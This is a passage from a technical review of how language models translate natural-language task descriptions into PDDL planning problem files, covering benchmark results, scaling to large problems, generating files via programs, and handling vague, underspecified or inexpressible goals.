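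The denominators for GPT-5.5 are smaller because the researchers left out three tasks that timed out. If these counted as failures, its final scores would be 91.7% and 95%.

GPT-4.1-mini's final score without an example is close to GPT-4o's 24.8%, but its files differ from GPT-4o's. All of them passed the conformance check, so superfluous types are unlikely to explain the errors. The planner solved 39 of the 60 files, but only 16 were equivalent to the reference, so at least 23 files (38%) had a plan for a different task. This is a better estimate of silent errors than the gap in the original results, although it covers only one small model and a few dozen tasks.

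The worked example more than doubled the number of equivalent files GPT-4.1-mini produced on its first attempt. In Gripper, half of its final files passed all of the pipeline's checks with the example, and none did without it. But the example did not reduce the silent errors. With it, 50 files were solvable and 25 were equivalent, so at least 25 were solvable but described a different task. The example seems to have made some unsolvable files correct and others solvable but still wrong.

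The descriptions also made a large difference. Rosa and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini on the same three domains in AutoPlanBench, a benchmark for which a program turns each fact of the reference problem into a sentence. Without an example, 48 of the 57 files it completed were equivalent to the reference. The model could evidently write PDDL for these domains when the text listed the facts one by one, so Planetarium's descriptions probably caused much of its trouble on that benchmark. However, the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, and Rosa and colleagues do not give separate scores for Planetarium's explicit and abstract descriptions, which would have shown how much the descriptions mattered.

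For GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the gap between solvable and correct files nearly disappeared. Every final file from both models was solvable. When GPT-5.5 was given no example, four of its files (7%) were not equivalent to the reference, a far lower error rate than GPT-4o's. Those four files passed all of the pipeline's checks, including the critic.

### How far the two experiments can be compared

The two experiments tested no models in common, so the rise from 24.8% to more than 90% reflects both better models and different conditions. Some of those conditions matter less than one might expect.

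Rosa and colleagues' detailed prompt tells the model to follow the typing rules of the supplied domain, which addresses the most common fault in the original experiment. It also asks for complete initial and goal facts, and gives `(arm-empty)` as an example of a fact the model should not leave out. The prompt would probably have helped GPT-4o, perhaps a great deal in Gripper. But with this same prompt, GPT-4.1-mini got 18.3% of its first files right and GPT-5.5 got 93.2%, so the prompt alone can't account for a difference that large.

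The repair rounds explain even less of the difference. Without an example, they added two equivalent files for Opus 4.7 and none for GPT-5.5. With an example, they added one for each model. Both models were already above 90% on the first attempt, which is the fairer comparison with the original results because Zuo and colleagues gave each model one try.

The sample is small enough that Opus 4.7's perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of 94%, and it is unclear whether Opus 4.7 is better than GPT-5.5. The main finding still holds, because both are far better than GPT-4.1-mini on these tasks. The intervals treat the 60 tasks as a random draw from the test set. If Rosa and colleagues chose them another way, the uncertainty about the whole test set is larger.

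A more serious problem is that the tasks in the rerun were small. Across the Planetarium and AutoPlanBench tasks in these three domains, the references averaged 13 initial facts and 4.8 goal facts, and none had more than 11 goal facts. A complete Blocks World goal of 11 facts describes at most nine blocks if the arm is empty, and the initial state for nine blocks needs at most 19 facts. If the goals in the Planetarium Blocks World tasks were written out in full, as in the paper, those tasks therefore had a size of at most about 30. In the earlier version of the dataset, 87% of Blocks World pairs had a size above 40.

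If errors are independent, as in the earlier calculation, a model that gets 96.7% of 18-fact files right, as Opus 4.7 did on its first attempt at tasks of roughly that size, would get about $0.967^{60/18} \approx 89\%$ of 60-fact files right. The true figure could be higher or lower, and finding it would require running the model on the larger tasks. Those tasks are available, and a program can score them in milliseconds.

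The newer models may also have seen the benchmark during training, since Zuo and colleagues published the descriptions together with the reference problems long before GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 came out. There is some evidence against simple copying. The 14 equivalent files from Opus 4.7 that failed structural match can't be copies of the reference problems, and neither can the seven such files that GPT-5.5 wrote without an example. Training on the benchmark could still have taught the models what its odd sentences mean and which facts its reference problems include. Researchers could check this by writing new templates for the same domains and comparing the scores.

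The rerun is good evidence that strong 2026 models translate nearly all small Planetarium tasks correctly, usually on the first attempt. It provides little evidence about the large tasks that make up most of the benchmark, and a newer model can still do badly on the small ones, as GPT-4.1-mini did.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, August 2026), a survey of methods for specifying and checking what AI agents do, still cites the older figures. It concludes that specification is the bottleneck, on the evidence that "only 24.8 % to 34.2 %" of translations into PDDL are semantically correct on one benchmark. The lower figure is for GPT-4o without an example and the higher one is for the fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B, so the range covers two models from 2024 under different conditions. It does not include the weaker Gemma models or separate typing errors from other errors.

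The survey's main search ended in May 2026, before Rosa and colleagues' results appeared. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, which in their system means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.

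## Results on other domains, numeric and timed tasks, and larger problems

The near-perfect Planetarium scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 come from small tasks in three classical domains. Rosa and colleagues also ran their pipeline on three other classical domains and on tasks with numbers and durations. For these, structural match is the only comparison with the reference, and it is so strict that the results are hard to interpret. Other researchers have tested files with hundreds or thousands of facts.

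### Depot, Logistics and Satellite

The three additional classical domains come from AutoPlanBench, which was built to test how well language models choose actions. In Depot, trucks carry crates between sites and hoists stack them on pallets. Logistics is about delivering packages, and Satellite about scheduling observations. *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning* (2023) explains how AutoPlanBench composes each description from English snippets for the predicates and actions.

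Rosa and colleagues used a template to generate the descriptions from the reference problems, so `(at crate_0 depot_1)`, `(clear crate_0)` and `(on crate_0 crate_2)` become a statement that crate_0 is at depot_1, is clear and is on crate_2. The model only has to reverse the template, so high scores show that it can use a domain's vocabulary, but not that it can work out what a person means.

In this format, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 made no semantic errors in Blocks World, Gripper and Floortile. All their final files were equivalent to the reference, and all but one also matched it structurally. In Depot, Logistics and Satellite, the results were much less uniform:

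| Model | Worked example | First file matches (%) | Final file matches (%) | Final file passes all checks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | no | 66.7 | 56.7 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | yes | 71.7 | 65.0 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | no | 65.0 | 66.7 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | yes | 95.0 | 98.3 | 100 |
| Opus 4.7 | no | 59.3 | 61.0 | 93.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | yes | 66.7 | 66.7 | 100 |

Without an example, GPT-4.1-mini's first files matched the reference slightly more often than those of two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. This probably doesn't mean its files were better, because the planner found no plan for a third of its final files but solved every final file from the stronger models. The stronger models' mismatches are probably of a different kind from GPT-4.1-mini's.

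GPT-5.5 without an example and Opus 4.7 with one both matched 40 of 60 references. If each domain supplied 20 tasks, a model could get this score by matching every reference in two domains and none in the third, perhaps because it always declared some objects with a different type. A single worked example raised GPT-5.5's score to 59. Since the description already listed the facts, the example more likely showed the model a convention than helped it understand the text. This is a guess, because Rosa and colleagues don't publish separate scores for the three domains, and it doesn't explain why the example helped Opus 4.7 so little.

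Opus 4.7 has 93.2% in the last column because four of its 59 files failed the parser. The planner read and solved all 59, so the two programs apparently accept different files as valid PDDL.

### What PDDL 2.1 adds to a problem file

Fox and Long (2011), in *PDDL2.1*, describe the version of the language that they developed for the 2002 planning competition. It adds numeric quantities, actions that take time, and an optional metric in the problem file. In one of their examples, a truck in Rome has to get to Paris and a car in Paris has to get to Rome. In shortened form, the problem file looks like this:

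```
(:init (at truck Rome)
       (at car Paris)
       (= (fuel-level truck) 100)
       (= (fuel-required Rome Paris) 35)
       (= (total-fuel-used) 0)
       ...)
(:goal (and (at truck Paris) (at car Rome)))
(:metric minimize (total-fuel-used))
```

The truck can drive straight to Paris for 35 units of fuel or go through Berlin for 80. The car needs 70 units either way, so the best plan uses 105 units and the detour raises the total to 150. Both plans reach the goal, and the first is better only because of the metric in the last line of the file. Fox and Long still allow a planner to ignore the metric while it searches and use it only to evaluate the resulting plan.

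Wrong numbers have much the same effects as wrong facts. If the model writes 1,000 instead of 100 for the truck's fuel, the planner still finds a plan, because extra fuel never prevents a drive. If the model writes 30, the truck can't leave Rome and the planner reports failure. An error in the fuel needed for a road may only change the route. If the model wrote 350 units for the direct road to Paris, which is more than the truck has, the planner would send the truck through Berlin and return a valid but wasteful plan.

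Durations are specified mostly in the domain file. Fox and Long's `load-truck` action takes five units of time, and the truck must stay in place throughout. A duration can also depend on a quantity such as `(travel-time ?y ?z)`, whose values the problem file must then supply.

The metric can only use quantities defined in the domain file. The vehicle domain includes fuel but not distance, so a problem file for it cannot set the shortest route in kilometres as the objective. If a model adds a distance counter to the problem file, the file will fail the conformance check.

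### Results on numeric and timed tasks

For PDDL 2.1, Rosa and colleagues prepared numeric and timed variants of Depot, Driverlog (drivers who walk to trucks and make deliveries) and Rovers (planetary rovers that collect samples). Each of the six variants has ten tasks, and every reference has a metric. The tasks are small, averaging 23 initial facts or values and fewer than two goal facts.

| Model | Worked example | Final file passes all checks (%) | Final file matches the reference (%) |
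|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | no | 50.0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | yes | 73.3 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | no | 98.3 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | yes | 96.7 | 13.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | no | 93.3 | 25.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | yes | 100 | 21.7 |

The two strong models thus passed the checks on at least 93% of the tasks but matched the reference on at most 25%. Some of this gap comes from real errors and some from the strictness of the measure, but the published results don't show how much comes from each.

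Rosa and colleagues name two errors specific to PDDL 2.1: missing or incorrect metrics, and incomplete numeric starting values. The only example they print is the rover task with the missing `:metric` line, which is a real error.

The prompts may have encouraged such omissions. Rosa and colleagues describe their generation prompt as asking for metrics where applicable, but the template they print mentions only objects, initial state and goal. It also tells the model not to add requirements that the description doesn't imply. The critic's template goes further and reminds it that "a PDDL problem specifies only objects, initial state, and goal", which is false for all 60 of these tasks. A critic that follows this instruction has no reason to look for a metric. (The strong models' critics had a slightly adapted version.)

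The same rover task also shows how a correct file could fail. GPT-4.1-mini gave the rover 100 units of energy at the start. The printed description requires tracking the rover's energy but doesn't give a starting amount. If the reference has 80, the file fails the match, even though not even a person could tell from the description that the amount should be 80 rather than 100.

The runs with a worked example suggest that the two named errors don't account for most of the strong models' mismatches. Every task in the set has a metric, so the example presumably showed that one was expected, yet GPT-5.5 matched only eight of the 60 references. Half of the tasks are timed variants, which Rosa and colleagues treat as purely temporal, so their files should need few or no numeric values. Even if all eight matches were timed tasks, the other 22 timed files didn't match, probably because of differences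 in the objects, the ordinary facts or the wording of the metric. Any of these differences could be a mistake or just another way of encoding the task.

The manual audit found 17 of 24 files faithful to their descriptions, but all 24 came from GPT-4.1-mini, and the published counts combine classical and PDDL 2.1 tasks. It therefore doesn't establish how often GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 wrote correct files. Their match rates are best read as a rough lower bound, and the true rates could be far higher. Rosa and colleagues could narrow this down with data they already have, because their program compares objects, initial facts, goal facts and the metric separately. Counting the failures in each comparison would at least show how many files lacked the right metric.

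### How correctness changes with size

The largest test of problem files so far used models from 2024. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (Vyas, Graux and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 13,203 descriptions from Planetarium, giving them the domain file but no worked example. The best model, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, wrote equivalent files for about 32% of the descriptions. GPT-4o-mini had the highest share of parseable files but one of the lowest shares of equivalent ones.

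Vyas and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the number of actions needed to solve them:

| Model | Up to 10 actions (%) | 11 to 50 actions (%) | More than 50 actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 32.3 | 33.3 | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 28.1 | 11.3 |

Both models did much worse on the longest tasks, although the medium ones were no harder than the short ones. Plan length is only an indirect measure of file size, since a task with many blocks can need few moves.

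Many of the incorrect files still had high text overlap with the reference files. Vyas and colleagues conclude that such models could draft files for an expert to correct. That may save typing, but the expert still has to find the wrong fact in a file that looks correct.

Newer models handle large files far better, at least when the description is explicit. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made 200 Blocks World problems with 5 to 100 blocks. The descriptions list every fact ("block 8 is on top of block 35"). One of the 100-block problems has 179 initial facts and 100 goal facts, several times as many as a typical Planetarium task, and takes at least 74 actions to solve.

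Jiang and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and an older open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. When the models planned directly, none solved more than 20% of the 30-block problems. When they wrote problem files instead, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed at 100% up to 100 blocks. Qwen's stayed above 70% up to 80 blocks but fell to 30% at 100.

Gemini's result is better than would be expected if errors were independent. Opus 4.7's first-attempt score on the small Planetarium tasks would then fall to about 59% for files with 279 facts. Size alone therefore needn't prevent a strong model from writing correct files. But these descriptions have one phrase per fact, so the result is little evidence of how models would do on large tasks with abstract descriptions, which Planetarium also contains.

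Most of Qwen's errors were of a kind that a planner can't detect. Of the outputs Jiang and colleagues analysed, 64% had extra initial facts and 57% were missing goal facts, while 14% were missing initial facts and 21% had extra goal facts. Missing initial facts, which Liu and colleagues had singled out in LLM+P, were the least common of these four errors.

Jiang and colleagues then split the work into parts for the weaker model. It first writes the names and the list of objects in one call. It then receives the domain file and one sentence of the description at a time, and writes one line of PDDL for each sentence. A program joins the lines. This raised Qwen's score at 100 blocks from 30% to 100%, so its earlier errors evidently came from the length of the text rather than the meaning of any one sentence. However, the method requires each sentence to state one fact, and people rarely describe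 a hundred objects that way.

### Having the model write a program

A short description can stand for a very large problem file. Jiang and colleagues call such tasks "unraveling problems". One of their examples describes 100 blocks in two stacks, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, with the numbers in each increasing from top to bottom. This corresponds to 103 initial facts in the file. In other domains, the file grows faster as the problem gets larger. The description in the paper's elevator example gives one rule for the travel cost of slow elevators and one for fast ones, but the file needs 90 separate costs for 10 floors and would need 9,900 for 100 floors.

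Instead of writing all these facts, the model can write a program that generates them. For the two stacks of blocks, the main part could look like this in Python:

```
for start in (1, 2):                   # odd stack, then even stack
    stack = range(start, 101, 2)       # from top to bottom
    init.append(f"(clear b{stack[0]})")
    for upper, lower in zip(stack, stack[1:]):
        init.append(f"(on b{upper} b{lower})")
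    init.append(f"(on-table b{stack[-1]})")
init.append("(arm-empty)")
```

For 1,000 blocks, only one number would change. Agarwal and Sreepathy's Translate-Infer-Compile uses the same idea but requires a person to write rules for each domain in advance. Jiang and colleagues instead have the model write the whole program from the description and the domain file, then ask it to review the repeating patterns in its code before it submits a final version.

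They compared this method with direct writing in Blocks World, Transport (vehicles that deliver packages over a road network), OpenStacks (scheduling a factory's orders) and ChildSnack (making sandwiches and serving them to children). Each domain has ten problems per size, with up to 100 blocks, locations, orders or children. Using programs, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored nearly perfectly throughout, and Qwen improved in most cases.

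Direct writing became unreliable in Blocks World and Transport. In the largest Transport problems, the model's output actually became shorter because it left out a large part of the initial state. In OpenStacks and ChildSnack, however, the two newer models did about as well without a program, so Jiang and colleagues tried direct writing on still larger problems:

| Problem | Gemini 3 Flash (%) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (%) |
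|---|---|---|
| OpenStacks, 300 orders | 90 | 100 |
| ChildSnack, 300 children | 80 | 90 |
| OpenStacks, 1,000 orders | not completed | 70 |

A ChildSnack problem with 300 children has about 2,000 facts if it is laid out like the paper's sample file. These facts are very regular, which probably makes them easier to write correctly. At such sizes, the main advantage of writing a program to generate the file may be that the model has less text to write, since the program's length hardly changes as the problem grows, while a directly written file keeps getting longer.

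For the largest problems, the planner often timed out or crashed, so Jiang and colleagues counted a file as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. They acknowledge that this may underestimate accuracy. They also designed the patterns in the descriptions, and chose ones that are easy to describe. A real warehouse with many exceptions would need a longer program, and the advantage over writing the file directly would shrink.

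A program can also repeat one misunderstanding throughout the file. In a ChildSnack problem that Jiang and colleagues print, children 2 to 11 belong at the first table, children 12 to 21 at the second, and child 1 and everyone from 22 onwards at the third. Qwen's program ignored these groups and divided the children evenly in numerical order. With 30 children, that puts children 1, 11 and 21 at the wrong tables. The planner would still find a plan, because a tray can go to any table, but the plan would send three sandwiches to places where nobody is waiting for them. However, the mistake is in a single line of code, where a reader is more likely to notice it than among hundreds of facts.

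In all these tasks, somebody knows the whole initial state. If an agent discovers it only while acting, the system can rebuild the problem file after each observation. *MemPlan* (2026) does this using observed facts, hypotheses and a memory of earlier steps. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that models that wrote guesses into the file solved about as many tasks as models that used only observed facts, but usually with more failed actions. The models that wrote guesses also treated the probabilities they were given almost as certainties.

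## Goals written by people: vague, underspecified or impossible to express

In nearly all the experiments so far, a program or a researcher started from a planning problem and derived the description from it. Such a description always has a correct translation, because its objects exist, the domain file has predicates for everything it mentions, and the intended goal is known. People who type their own requests leave out facts they take for granted, refer to objects indirectly, and ask for things the domain file cannot express. Tests on template text understate this difficulty, because they never penalize a model for answering every description with a complete problem file.

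The prompt that Rosa and colleagues gave their models suits text generated from templates. They instructed the models to output only valid PDDL and to aim for a problem that a planner can solve, and they specified which reading to prefer if the description is partly underspecified. A model that follows these instructions can't ask a question or refuse. If a user requested something impossible, the instruction to write a solvable problem might even lead the model to write a problem for a different task.

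### One intended goal, several acceptable goals, or none

Sometimes a person has one goal in mind but leaves part of it implicit. "Move KeyChain1 to the box with three books" refers to a single box, which a model can identify from the initial state. *OntoPlan* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which presents a planning system for household robots, gives a harder example: "Bring the book I was reading yesterday from the living room to my room." Only the speaker knows which book and room they mean, so the model has to ask.

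In other cases, several goals are equally acceptable. Someone who asks for a stack of two blocks may not care which two, so the model can pick any pair. (Planetarium's placeholder mode exists to score such answers fairly.)

A person's request may also be impossible to express as a PDDL goal. "Jump ten times" is a clear request, but a domain file that covers only weapons, ammunition and health has no way to count jumps. In that case, the correct response is to say that the goal cannot be expressed.

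A language model has to decide which parts of a request are requirements, and the wording alone doesn't always show this. *Distill* (2026), a paper on instructions to robots, discusses the request "use the mop to clean the spill". The model could write the goal as just `isClean(floor)`, which leaves the planner free to use something else. That is fine if the person mentioned the mop only because it is the usual tool, but not if they want the robot to use it. Requests can therefore include unnecessary details as well as leave out necessary ones.

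Whether a goal can be expressed also depends on the domain file. One of Nam and colleagues' tasks is to take a T-shirt from a bed, wash it in the washer and put it back. If the domain file has no predicate for clean clothes, an ordinary PDDL goal can only require the T-shirt to end up on the bed, where it already is. Their system avoids this by planning for a sequence of subgoals.

Another task is to open every door except the one to the home office, which must stay closed throughout. Fast Downward does not support such conditions, so the system adds a flag to the domain. Any action that breaks the condition sets the flag, and the goal requires the flag to be false at the end. Extending a domain file can therefore make it possible to express a request that the original file could not.

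### Which gaps GPT-3.5 could fill

Xie and colleagues carried out the first detailed study of such requests in 2023, testing two versions of GPT-3.5. The prompt contained the domain file, the objects, the initial state and usually one worked example, and the model had to write only the goal. Every task required the model to parse the text, and most also required at least one of four other skills: matching words to objects in the file, counting, reasoning about physical relations, and general knowledge.

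The household tasks took place in kitchens, living rooms and bedrooms based on ALFRED, a collection of instructions for a simulated robot. The loose score counts goals that achieve what the request says, and the strict score counts only those that also have no unnecessary conditions.

| Request | Skills besides parsing | Loose (%) | Strict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a sliced apple on the plate | none | 100 | 100 |
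| Put a pencil on a couch (the file has a sofa) | objects | 100 | 100 |
| Put one book next to another without moving the other | objects, physical | 99 | 99 |
| Move a key chain to the box with two books | objects, counting, physical | 96 | 96 |
| Move it to the box with three books | objects, counting, physical | 74 | 74 |
| Move it to the box with more books | objects, counting, physical | 86 | 86 |
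| Put it on the sofa with a certain book, which is in a box | objects, physical, knowledge | 59 | 59 |
| The same, with that box inside another box | objects, physical, knowledge | 53 | 53 |
| Cut some fruits and put them on the plate | objects, knowledge | 100 | 100 |
| Put the ice cream where it belongs | objects, knowledge | 80 | 75 |
| Set the table for two | all four | 100 | 100 |
| Prepare a meal | all four | 90 | 60 |
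| Clean up the kitchen | objects, physical, knowledge | 90 | 35 |

GPT-3.5 chose sensible tableware, such as two cups, two plates and utensils, in all 20 scenes when asked to "set the table for two", although the instruction names none of these objects. "The box with three books" is much more precise, but the model got it wrong in about a quarter of the tasks. A model can learn from text what a table setting usually includes, but the number of books in a box is specific to each initial state, so the model has to count them.

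The scores for the broadest requests depend heavily on how the researchers defined success. A kitchen passed the loose test if nothing was on the floor and every object was in a suitable place. The strict test also required the sink, the microwave and the oven to be empty. A person who asks for a clean kitchen could mean either, so the drop from 90% to 35% is weak evidence of whether the model understood the request. Each of these requests was also tested with only one wording and in only 20 scenes, and the perfect score for the table is compatible with a true success rate of 84%.

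Some implicit requirements are easy to overlook. A request to put one book next to Book4 included the sentence "Do not move Book4". When Xie and colleagues removed that sentence, the model wrote goals that required both books to be in a new place. This satisfied the request, but most people would expect Book4 to stay where it was.

In Blocks World, the results varied even more:

| Request | Skills besides parsing | Strict (%) |
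|---|---|---|
| Stacks described one relation at a time | none | 98.7 |
| Stacks listed from bottom to top or top to bottom | physical | 52.2 |
| Stacks in which several blocks have the same colour | objects | 14.5 |
| One stack of a given number of blocks | counting, physical | 57.3 |
| A given number of equally high stacks | counting, physical | 55.0 |
| One stack with a prime number of blocks | counting, physical, knowledge | 87.0 |
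| A given number of single-coloured stacks | objects, counting, physical | 19.0 |

Copying from the worked example explains the 55% for equally high stacks better than partial success at counting does. With 4 blocks, the number of stacks requested was always 2, the same as in the example. With 8 blocks the number requested was 2 or 4, and with 12 blocks it was 2, 3, 4 or 6, while the example had 4 stacks in both cases. A model that always built as many stacks as the example would score about 100% with 4 blocks, 50% with 8 and 25% with 12. GPT-3.5 scored 94%, 51% and 20%. Xie and colleagues looked at the goals and found that the model had copied the example's pattern in 90–95% of the tasks with 8 blocks and in 50–60% of those with 12.

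Copying also lowered the model's scores on unambiguous requests. The model scored 74.7% on stacks listed from bottom to top, the order of the goal facts in the worked example, but only 29.7% on stacks listed from top to bottom. When the researchers reversed the order in the example, the score for top-to-bottom requests rose to 78%.

GPT-3.5 is many generations old, so these rates don't predict how a 2026 model would score. The study still shows that vague requests aren't necessarily the hard ones, and that a precise request can fail because it depends on facts the model has to look up.

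### Understanding the domain, inferring the goal and writing it in PDDL

Xie and colleagues divide translation into three steps. The model has to understand the domain and the current state, infer what the person wants, and write that goal in PDDL. They write the probability of a goal $g$, given the prompt $q$, as

$$p(g \mid q) = \iint p(g \mid z, m, q)\, p(z \mid m, q)\, p(m \mid q)\, dm\, dz,$$

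where $m$ is the model's information about the domain and $z$ is the goal it has inferred but not yet written down.

To find out which step failed, they asked the model about each one separately. For the request about three books, they asked which box had three books in the initial state, to test understanding, and which object the key chain should go into, to test inference. If the model answered both correctly in English but still wrote a wrong goal, the problem was probably in writing the PDDL.

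The numbers of correct answers below follow from the published percentages. They cover only the tasks for which the model wrote a wrong goal.

| Request | Wrong goals | Correct about the initial state | Correct about the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box with two books | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Box with three books | 26 | 14 | 3 |
| Box with more books | 14 | 13 | 4 |
| Sofa with a book in a box | 41 | 37 | 7 |
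| Sofa with a book in a box inside a box | 47 | 22 | 9 |
| Total | 132 | 90 | 23 |

In 109 of these 132 failures, GPT-3.5 also gave the wrong destination in English, so PDDL was not the main obstacle. In at least 67 of them, it could identify the relevant fact about the initial state but didn't use it to find the destination. For example, it could identify the box with more books but then put the key chain somewhere else. Xie and colleagues point out that the method is imperfect because a changed prompt can affect more than one step, but the result suggests that a better parser or a syntax reminder would have fixed few of these goals.

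In Blocks World, the model seems to have had trouble even with the first step. When asked yes-or-no questions about single facts, such as whether one block was on another, it was right about 40–60% of the time, no better than guessing. Xie and colleagues conclude that it didn't understand what the predicates meant and built its goals by following the example.

GPT-3.5 also tended to write goals for requests that made no sense. When asked to put two oranges on the table in a scene without oranges, it added `Orange_1` and `Orange_2` to the goal. A conformance check can catch this error if a program supplies the object list, but a model that writes the whole file can declare the oranges too, and the check would then miss the error. When told to put a sliced plate on the table, GPT-3.5 added a goal fact saying that the plate was sliced, although it answered "No" when asked directly whether a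 plate can be sliced.

### Ninety goals from a games company

In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested whether newer models notice when a request cannot be translated into PDDL. They collected 90 goals from employees of their company, Filuta AI. People with no PDDL modelling experience and no access to the domain files wrote more than half of them. The goals covered four competition domains (Rovers, Barman, Woodworking and Parking) and four domains modelled on video games (two strategy games, a shooter and a city-building adventure).

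Half of the goals were expressible in their domain, such as "Fire the gun at least once, then reload it". The other 45 were not, for various reasons:

- "harvest 10000 resources within 20 minutes of gameplay" sets a time limit, but the domain has no clock.
- "Eliminate a bot with a shotgun" names a weapon, but the domain apparently doesn't record which weapon eliminated a bot.
- "build an army of 5 tanks" is ambiguous on purpose, because the game has several kinds of tank.
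- "Verify you can't shoot when there is no ammo" is about something that should be impossible, while a PDDL goal describes a state to reach. A tester could ask the planner for the forbidden state and expect it to find no plan, but that would test the rules in the domain file and not the game itself.

Each model received the domain file, a list of objects with their types, and one request. It then had to write either the goal or a short explanation of why the goal could not be expressed. All six models gave the right kind of answer 92% to 96% of the time.

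The published rates have only two decimals, but with 90 goals that is enough to recover the number of errors. GPT-4.1's rate of 0.92 must mean 83 correct answers, since 82 would round to 0.91 and 84 to 0.93. It therefore made seven errors. Balyo and colleagues report that four were invented goals for inexpressible requests and two were refusals of expressible ones, which leaves one wrong goal. The same subtraction gives the last column for the other models:

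| Model | Correct | Errors | Invented goals | Wrong refusals | Invalid syntax | Wrong goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.92 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| o3 | 0.93 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.94 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.96 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.94 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.93 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In 27 of the 33 errors, the model was wrong about whether the goal could be expressed. Each model invented a goal for two to four of the 45 inexpressible requests and wrote a wrong goal for at most two of the 45 expressible ones. The best and worst models differ by only three errors, which is too few to rank them.

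If a model translated the shotgun request into a goal of eliminating some bot with any weapon, the planner could find a plan, and the tester would believe that the test had included the shotgun.

How much each kind of error matters depends on how many requests are inexpressible. Together, the six models invented goals for 6.7% of the inexpressible requests and wrote wrong goals for 1.9% of the expressible ones. At these rates, if 100 out of 1,000 requests were inexpressible, the models would invent about 7 goals and write about 17 wrong ones, so wrong goals would be the bigger problem. This estimate is rough because the 1.9% rate is based on only five wrong goals.

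The rate of wrong goals is also low partly because some requests were easy. The 15 goals printed in the paper for the competition domains are as explicit as template text ("Park car_00 at curb_0 with car_07 directly behind it"), and all are expressible. All 45 inexpressible goals come from the shooter and the strategy games.

For expressible requests, a program accepted any goal identical to a reference and a PDDL expert judged the rest, so the result depends partly on how strictly the expert interpreted each request. "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" counts as expressible, although a PDDL goal can express only the amount, and the speed would need a metric. For inexpressible requests, a program counted every refusal as correct, and nobody checked whether the explanation was right.

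Balyo and colleagues have a commercial interest in the models doing well overall, because their company uses planning to test games, but they have no obvious reason to favour one model over another. They also refined the prompt through trials and don't mention a separate set of goals for the final test, so the scores may be somewhat optimistic.

Balyo and colleagues revised their prompt after an early version often led models to invent goals. They listed the reasons a goal might be inexpressible and told the models to explain the problem in that case, which reduced the number of invented goals. They also asked for simple goals with as few predicates as necessary, because long and convoluted ones had often been wrong. They don't publish scores from before and after each change.

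Another change was to remove the initial state, because the models did worse when it was long. This works for requests that name their objects or describe a type of object. It would not work for "the box with three books", because the model would have no information about what each box contains.

### Asking the person

Refusing an ambiguous request avoids planning for the wrong task, but the person still has to guess what to change. A question can resolve the ambiguity directly. Xie and colleagues tried this by adding "ask a question if it is not achievable" to the prompt. GPT-3.5 then flagged the missing oranges but still didn't flag the sliced plate.

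*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether models can choose the right question to ask when a request is underspecified, meaning that a missing fact prevents any solution. The paper distinguishes this from ambiguity, where a request has several readings and each can be solved. Its PDDL test uses Blocks World problems with an incomplete initial state. One more observation would reveal the shortest plan, and the model has to pick the right question from a list that averages 46 options.

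The best models at the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose correctly in only 40–50% of cases. That is far better than the roughly 3% expected from guessing, but they still asked a useless question about half the time. They also rarely chose "not sure" when Li and colleagues offered it. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

Nam and colleagues provide more direct evidence that questions help. Their system uses GPT-4o to interpret the instruction, search a record of the building and write the goal, while Fast Downward finds the plan. The system can ask the user about an unclear instruction before writing the goal. When a person answered its questions, it reached the intended goal for eight of ten ambiguous instructions.

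They also ran the same ten instructions with an automatic reply to every question: "Do not ask follow-up questions. Make reasonable assumptions and continue planning." The system then produced eight executable plans, but only one reached the intended goal. The other seven solved the wrong task. The sample is small, with 95% intervals of 49–94% for the answered questions and 2–40% for the automatic reply, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance.

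Of ten infeasible instructions, the system asked for clarification on nine and planned for the wrong object or goal on one. One instruction was to bring five books from a living room that had only three. The system reported which three it had found and asked whether to continue with those. This is more useful than only reporting failure, since the person may well be happy with three books.

Questions help only if the system detects that it needs to ask. Nam and colleagues also tested 150 ordinary instructions, again with the automatic reply. The system returned 149 plans, all executable, but the success rates for the five buildings imply only 133 completed tasks. The other 16 plans did not do what the instruction required. Most failures came from matching a phrase in the instruction to the wrong object or place.

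A system that asks about everything would avoid some of these errors, but it would also annoy its users. *CATWAY* (2026), a paper on robots that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it, handles this by giving each outcome a cost. In one of its prompts, executing an ambiguous instruction costs 5, and asking an unnecessary question costs 1. Correct execution and a necessary question cost nothing. If $p$ is the probability that the instruction is ambiguous, and it is otherwise clear, asking is cheaper when

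$$1 - p < 5p, \quad\text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

The robot should therefore ask even if it is 80% sure it has understood. The paper doesn't use PDDL, but the same calculation could determine whether a model should write the problem file or ask first. The calculation needs a realistic estimate of $p$, however, and models that rarely express uncertainty may not provide one.

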